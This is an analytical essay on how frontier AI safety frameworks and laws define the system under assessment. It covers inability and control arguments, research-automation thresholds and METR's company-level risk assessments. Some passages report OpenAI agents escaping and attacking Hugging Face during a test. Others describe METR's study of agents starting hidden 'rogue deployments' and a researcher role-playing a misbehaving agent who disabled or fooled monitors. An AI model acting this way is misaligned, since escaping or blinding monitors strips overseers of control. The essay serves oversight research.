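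AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of progress may be roughly proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.83 would then make progress about 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had come nowhere near doubling its pace of progress. The company also uses that doubling as a threshold.

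If Kwa is even roughly right, the second premise of the argument for inclusion has strong support. An autonomy test could correctly find that Anthropic's agents lack the judgement to run a research programme, while the researchers who use those agents get about twice as much done. That result would be little help in predicting how soon the company could finish a successor.

### Why self-reports mislead

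Asking workers how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents, but in March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

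Gains in speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week. She worked about 40 times as fast, but she would never have spent a week on a dashboard, so the gain in value is much smaller. Anthropic describes a larger example, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it.

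People also find it hard to imagine how they would have done without AI. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

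Survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and the most enthusiastic users may have been the most willing to reply. Even a representative sample would not help if respondents understood the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what Anthropic's fourfold figure means. On one straightforward reading, AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than the poll suggests.

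METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. Managers can see what a team delivers and have less reason to mistake being busy for doing useful work. But they would also have to guess what the team would have delivered without AI, and at a company where agents write most of the code, there may be no team working without AI for comparison.

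## Which system do frontier safety frameworks and laws refer to?

Developers rarely choose a system boundary from scratch, because their safety frameworks and a growing number of laws already specify what they must assess. In most of these documents, that is a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company frameworks share an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate "the full capabilities of the model". The detailed rules often also cover tools, internal use and the people a model might help, but they rarely specify how many copies of the model will run.

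Two of the best-known company frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Among laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets duties for AI developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Outside AI research automation, the four documents draw the boundary as follows:

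| Document | Unit named | Tools | Number of copies | Internal use | Human users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | "AI systems" in thresholds, "models" in reporting rules | Access to sensitive assets, for sabotage | No number | Yes, if it adds significant risk | Yes, for weapons |
| OpenAI's framework | "The model" in most thresholds, "deployment" in the scope | Yes, with the best available scaffolds | No number | Yes, for major new agents | Yes, for misuse |
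| EU code | "General-purpose AI models with systemic risk" | Yes, matching expected use | A possible source of risk | Yes, during development | Yes, including how many |
| SB 53 | "Frontier model" | Not specified | No number | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for weapons |

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic describes its thresholds as covering "capability or usage", and its threshold for sabotage depends on both. It applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Only the third condition describes the model itself. Together, the three conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

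Suppose an agent at an AI company corrects the spelling in technical manuals. A year later, the same model prepares its successor's training data and runs the successor's safety tests. The model has no new skills, but it may now have crossed the threshold. Repeating a capability test would not reveal the change, so the company has to keep track of what its staff let the agents do.

Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that sabotage will not happen. The argument can rely heavily on limited capabilities at first, while the risk is only plausible. Later it will probably also need monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about how models are inclined to behave. Developers could also show that their models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Whether anyone notices depends partly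 on how closely the developer checks the model's work, so a developer that halved its code reviews could make this inability claim false without changing the model.

The weapons thresholds include human users more directly. One covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Like the data analyst example in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, this threshold concerns a person with an AI system. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, a second threshold covered help with novel weapons for users such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic revised that threshold in version 3.3, in May (Anthropic, 2026).

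### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. This includes frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and agents for internal use only that substantially advance the frontier. It also includes major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, so a model can need a new assessment even if the model itself has not changed.

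Most of the thresholds refer to "the model", but what they describe varies. The lower biological threshold concerns a model that gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The higher one also covers a model that is connected to laboratory equipment and completes the whole process without human intervention. The higher cybersecurity threshold mentions "a tool-augmented model".

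Under OpenAI's testing rules, a threshold for a model in effect applies to the best agent that testers can build from it. Testers try to approximate the most that an attacker could get out of the model by using its strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to let people download the model, testers should also train it further. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving.

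It does not represent a fleet in the same way. The lower cybersecurity threshold does cover models that remove bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations", so it includes the larger volume of attacks that Goemans and colleagues left out. Once a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". But the framework does not define "large-scale" or require a test with many agents.

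OpenAI also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a developer can make about safeguards against a misaligned model. Another is "system architecture", the claim that a model cannot do harm because it lacks the necessary access or permissions. By Clymer and colleagues' definitions, the first is an inability argument and the second is a control argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to meet the higher cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had concluded that, "with the right tools and access", Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because one successful setup is enough for such a finding, an inability claim has to cover every realistic setup.

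### How OpenAI's boundary moved in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI decided that the framework was too narrow. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to link safeguards across training and deployment and to take better account of the environments in which models operate.

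The attack exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, and had not monitored every run that used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the model that escaped was not being monitored because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI had in effect relied on a mistaken inability argument to decide which activities to monitor.

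OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It also sets security requirements for individual "workloads", or computing jobs.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

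These changes bring much more activity inside the boundary, especially before release. But after the July incident, a safety case for one training run also has to address contact with other runs.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind already required safety case reviews before external launches, and the framework's September 2025 version extended them to some large-scale internal deployments.

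In its February 2025 framework, Meta starts with threat scenarios and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. This requires assumptions about that person's skills and the other tools available, so the boundary includes more than the model, even though Meta applies the conclusion to the model. Amazon's framework from the same month is closer to the traditional pattern, in which a company tests its most capable models before releasing them publicly.

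### What the laws cover

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither threshold depends on how many agents run. However, large frontier developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

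OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's compliance document for both SB 53 and the EU code. It covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. A model counts if it would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, even if the disaster also depends on what its users do.

The harm must also arise from "a single incident". If a fleet running one model carried out 10,000 unrelated frauds costing $200,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each fraud would be far below the limit. Unless a regulator treated the frauds as one incident, a company could correctly conclude that its model posed no catastrophic risk of this kind under the definition.

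New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, combines a test for models with a test for companies, as California's law does. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The EU code gives the clearest rules about a model's surroundings. It applies to providers of models, not of complete AI systems, but requires them to consider the software that might surround a model and the computing power available to run it. Testers must try to match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and they must match its expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent tools and scaffolding. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes running many copies in parallel, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. A company following the code can therefore choose how to test a fleet, but it can't reasonably treat the size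 of the fleet as irrelevant.

### The case for testing models

A model is a convenient unit because its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same until the developer changes them. A test result therefore still describes the same model days later. A fleet, by contrast, can double in size overnight, and its users can change their methods at any time. Release is also a natural point for a decision, since a developer can still withhold a model that fails its tests.

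OpenAI gives its own practical reasons. It closely tracks a dangerous capability only if it can measure that capability, and it says that frequent releases require tests that can keep up. It also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because many carry over from one deployment to another. When it published the framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. A company relying on inability had good reason to focus on the model, because a model too weak to be dangerous with the best available tools would probably be safe in most products.

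This reasoning is fairly convincing for one agent in a good scaffold, but much less convincing for a fleet of agents. Testing before release also comes too late for dangers inside the company, where staff often use a model first, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accepts that testing models is a poor way to manage some harms. It says "system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, may be a better response to influence operations, in which people use AI to manipulate public opinion. One persuasive message shows little about a campaign, because much of the harm comes from how many messages people send and to whom.

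### Anthropic's Risk Reports

An entity-level assessment is a risk assessment of a whole company and all its models. Anthropic introduced its version, the Risk Report, in February 2026 and plans to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic described the first as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, "not scoped to a single AI model."

The first report covered four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. For each danger, Anthropic described the threat, the relevant models, what they could do and how people used them. It then described its safeguards and estimated the remaining risk. The system cards Anthropic publishes with each new model contain less information about how capabilities and safeguards combine.

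Assessing all of a company's models can reveal risks that assessing only its best model would miss, because a moderately capable model with weak safeguards can be more useful to an attacker than a very capable one with strong safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic discussed both Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 mattered because it was the most capable model that still had the company's lighter set of protections.

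The format also accounts for how people use models. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if its models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed all of it. It would consider such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior human employees do. The amount of human review therefore affects Anthropic's estimate, although its analysis starts with one model.

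For each danger, Anthropic also estimates the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. This extends the system boundary from a human-AI deployment to the whole industry. In its policy, Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what many developers do, and that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones to set the pace of AI development. An industry-wide estimate is useful for public policy, but a developer cannot use it as an inability argument about its own system.

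The reports can also omit some of the company's internal models. The policy requires them to cover all public models, but an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. For other internal models, Anthropic has to judge the risk before deciding whether the report must cover the model, so if it underestimates the risk, it could leave the model out of the report meant to catch that error.

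Timing creates another gap. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that it belongs in the report, rather than within 30 days of staff starting to use it. If agents' time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, their capabilities could change a great deal between two reports.

Most of the February analysis concentrated on Opus 4.6. This sensibly limited the work, but the conclusions about the whole company depend on how well Opus 4.6 represents the other models. Anthropic also acknowledged that it knew less about how outside organisations used its models than about its own use, so the assessment is more informative about Anthropic's own staff and agents than about customers' deployments.

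### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR applied the entity-level approach to several companies at once. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity" and to combine the results into assessments of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first attempt.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR ran its own tests, prepared a private report for each company, and then wrote a public report on all four.

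METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one despite the company's safeguards, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

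These conclusions are partly about inability and partly about control. METR found that agents were noticeably worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at work whose results are easy to check. This is evidence about the agents themselves, but whether they could survive an investigation also depends on how good the investigators are.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR thinks current models would find such an attack very hard, because monitors can usually read the reasoning that models rely on for difficult tasks. This argument would be weaker if models learned to plan without writing down their reasoning, even if they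 became no better at hacking.

METR considers repeated assessments of companies much more promising for detecting misalignment than assessments of single models at release. Company assessments cover internal models, groups of agents, monitoring and the staff who would respond to an incident. Assessors can also return when a company changes how it uses AI, whether or not it has released anything.

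The pilot was voluntary, and METR openly describes the concessions this involved. A company could withdraw without the public finding out until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise such information, and METR usually noted this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not central to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, none of the four companies can use the public report on its own as a safety case, because a finding about internal agents in general may not apply to that company's agents or monitors.

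The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. Later, in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

METR's pilot covered one month at four companies. Its main question excluded customer misuse and any work a company had authorised. If engineers and thousands of agents build a much more capable successor with the company's approval, that does not count as a rogue deployment, however quickly they finish.

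## Do AI research automation thresholds refer to a model, a group of agents or a company?

AI research automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that improve AI systems. Several companies have set a capability threshold for it, because AI that speeds up its own development could improve faster than people can check the results. These thresholds are the closest that company policies come to the claim that a system cannot build a more capable successor. But they don't all refer to the same system. Some describe one AI system doing a researcher's job, while others describe what AI adds to a whole research staff. A rate-of-progress threshold depends on how fast AI capabilities improve, whatever combination of people, agents and chips produces the improvement.

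Anthropic's threshold has changed the most. The company has rewritten it several times since early 2025 and announced in November 2026 that it had met the current version.

### Anthropic's two thresholds of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained two thresholds for AI research. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the entire job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, so its unit is one worker. An agent would have crossed this threshold if Anthropic could give it a junior researcher's account and assignments instead of hiring a person.

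The AI R&D-5 threshold was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in the computation used for training with improvements that get more out of the same computation. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, the computation used to train frontier models grew 4.2 times a year, while better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, which is 35<sup>2</sup>, or roughly 1,000 times.

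The unit for this second calculation was "the world's most capable model", whichever company had built it. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed while a leading rival continued at the usual pace, the measure would have shown no change until Anthropic overtook the rival.

To rule out both thresholds, Anthropic considered it sufficient to show that a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was sensible for AI R&D-4, since an agent that can't do such tasks can't do a junior researcher's job. For AI R&D-5, it also required assuming that such an agent could not greatly speed up the people using it. That was plausible for the tools of early 2025, but agents have since surpassed the test by a wide margin.

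The one-worker threshold became hard to apply as well. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in a new version of the policy.

### From one worker to the pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one. The new threshold covered AI systems that could fully automate, "or otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Anthropic would assess only AI research for the time being. Its working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to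 2024 pace into one year.

That definition refers to a model, but no model can compress two years of progress without chips to run experiments on and, for now, people to direct those experiments. The definition was also ambiguous about what had to double. When Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* in April 2026, it explained that it meant the rate of progress in "aggregate AI capabilities", not the productivity of researchers.

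Anthropic presented this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. But the difference was large for anyone who had read version 3.0 the other way. In the formula Kwa used to estimate research speed at Anthropic, doubling researchers' productivity makes AI progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times the productivity. The fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 would already have crossed the threshold on the looser reading.

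The threshold changed again with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The automation of AI research plausibly explains the increase, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

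The first condition measures the output of the whole company, including its staff, agents and computers, and the second concerns how much of the change is due to AI. Neither mentions a particular model. In about a year, Anthropic went from comparing an agent with one junior employee to comparing the company with its own past.

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count. The July revision gives mixed evidence. The new baseline is the fastest sustained rate in a period, which is at least as high as the average, so the revision probably made the threshold harder to reach. But Anthropic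 needs only a plausible link to AI, and it declared the threshold met four months after the revision.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This definition refers to a model, but whether it is met depends on the combined output of the research staff and their AI. If each researcher ran ten mediocre agents and gained as much from them as from one such engineer, OpenAI would have reached High even if no single agent could do the engineer's job.

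OpenAI's Critical level can be met in either of two ways, one defined by an agent and the other by the pace of model development. The first, which OpenAI treats as a leading indicator, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second, a lagging indicator, is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

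The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. A group of agents could qualify for the automation level, because the framework compares the AI with a team and does not limit their number.

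Amazon's framework of February 2025 sets its threshold at AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Unit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | AI does an entry-level researcher's entire job | One AI worker | One employee |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | AI causes two years of progress in one | The world's most capable model | Average pace, 2018 to 2024 |
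| Anthropic (July 2026) | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | A company | Fastest sustained pace before AI helped much |
| OpenAI, High | AI is worth a skilled assistant for every researcher | A research staff and its AI | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | One agent, or a company | The pace in 2024 |
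| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially sped up AI progress | AI development as a whole | Historical pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI does all the work of any team improving AI | A team of any size | The cost of the human team |
| Amazon | AI replaces researchers and develops dangerous frontier models by itself | The whole development process, without people | No baseline, since automation must be complete |

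These differences make the companies' announcements hard to compare. A company whose models improved at three times the 2024 pace, with people still choosing the experiments, would probably be past Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level. It would be below Amazon's threshold, OpenAI's Critical level and Google DeepMind's automation level. If all four companies were in this position, all except Anthropic could truthfully report that their AI had not reached the most serious level in their own framework.

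### Dangerous speed without full automation

Thresholds for complete automation have a more basic weakness, which is that AI could dramatically accelerate research without reaching them. METR made this point in May 2026 in reply to Anthropic's February *Risk Report*, which had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. Progress could become very fast if, for example, AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people decided only the overall direction of the research.

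Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week deciding what to investigate and interpreting the results, and 30 hours carrying out the work. If agents do those 30 hours of work almost instantly, she can direct four weeks' worth of research every week. In the formula Kwa used, which accounts for a fixed supply of chips, a fourfold increase in output per researcher makes AI progress about 2.1 times as fast. An inability argument based on the 10 hours of work that agents can't do would be correct, but the company would still have passed Anthropic's current threshold.

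The argument depends on how small a share of the work people still do. If deciding on the direction takes half the week, output per researcher can at most double, and progress speeds up by about 1.5 times. To double the pace of progress under this formula, people would have to do no more than about 28% of the work. Their share could also grow, since faster agents produce more results for someone to read and judge. An argument about a company therefore has to establish how much of the research its people still do and how much of that could become a bottleneck, and a test that shows agents failing at one part of the research doesn't measure either.

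METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied mainly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, such as its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field of research. It found little evidence about the risk in the report's small staff survey. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but a company that measures only AI research can't draw conclusions about other fields without it.

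The criticism also applies to Amazon's threshold. Google DeepMind's acceleration level and OpenAI's High level partly avoid it, because AI can reach both while people still do some of the work.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic first applied its July threshold in the August 2026 *Risk Report*. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. METR read a private version, which was less certain according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, and Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

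Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two rather than below two. This helps explain why METR, in its November review of the report, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

A central estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold, but it cannot support an inability argument. The developer would need to show that the true figure is below two, and no measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. By that standard, this estimate should have counted as a crossing in August.

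In early November, Anthropic warned in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic reported that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company expects its research to go.

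This example shows why a safety case has to state its boundary explicitly. "Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold" and "Anthropic has met the threshold" refer to the same threshold in the same week. Someone who read only the system card would have learned nothing false about the model, but might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not met the threshold either.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

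Between the August report and the November announcement, METR carried out its own investigation, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to test unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic did not offer. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

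Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks can be stated clearly and their results graded, so the estimate is less informative about open-ended work such as choosing a research programme.

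The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
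| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

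The result depends heavily on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change looks more likely. An outsider who tracks public releases therefore observes a smaller system than the one the threshold covers, and observes it later.

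The benchmark figures alone do not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because two lies within the interval and the other methods are consistent with almost no acceleration. The figures don't rule out a crossing either, since an inability argument would need the upper end of the interval to be below two, and it is 2.8.

METR's conclusion relied heavily on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed that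 the redactions made the work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not have changed the estimate of speed, but it could have shown whether safety work was keeping pace.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

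The second condition in Anthropic's threshold requires explaining the speed-up as well as measuring it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the causes. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

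The answer also depends on what "due to AI" means. Suppose capabilities are improving at 2 times the earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). Anthropic could therefore be moving at twice its old pace, mostly because of AI, even though AI alone has not doubled the pace.

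Anthropic's July threshold compares the present with the past, and the company has plausibly crossed it. A stricter threshold would compare the present with a world where its staff had no AI, and Anthropic might still be somewhat below that one. The two comparisons are easy to confuse in public accounts of the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), for instance, describes the factor of two as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI.

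Whether the cause of a speed-up should matter is debatable. If the danger is that models improve faster than anyone can check them, a speed-up from hiring is just as dangerous as one from AI, and the second condition could exempt a company that was moving too fast for other reasons. The best reason to keep the condition is that acceleration from AI can compound, because better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Hiring engineers does not compound in this way, so a threshold meant to give early warning of runaway progress should distinguish between the two causes.

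On November 6, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also worked out what a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies about the people inside the company. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which have not been growing faster than before, so better software has to supply the whole increase.

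By Anthropic's 2025 estimates, making two years' progress in one would require software to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before, if training computation grew at the same rate. In a normal year, computation grew 4.2 times and software improvements were worth a factor of 8.4, for a total of about 35. Two years' progress is 35 squared, so with computation still growing 4.2 times, software would have to improve by a factor of nearly 300, which is about 2.7 times the normal rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

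If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in progress, or between 4 and 9 times. Cotra then raises her estimate to roughly 10 times, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the building.

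The figure is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and each step in the calculation adds an assumption. It is higher than the 3.5 that Kwa's formula gives for a doubling, because Cotra counts the contribution of larger training runs separately and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Both calculations show that a rate threshold is reached late relative to AI's effect on staff, since researchers may already be getting several times as much done by the time their company's progress has doubled.

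### What a rate threshold captures and misses

A rate-of-progress threshold covers the whole human-AI deployment without testing every combination of people and agents. If a thousand agents coordinate unexpectedly well, or the staff find a clever way to divide work with them, the company's models improve faster and the measurement rises. This avoids the weakest step in an inability argument for a large fleet, which is inferring what the group can do from tests of its members. For a company worried about building successors too quickly, the threshold also measures something close to the danger, because it tracks the speed at which the company builds them.

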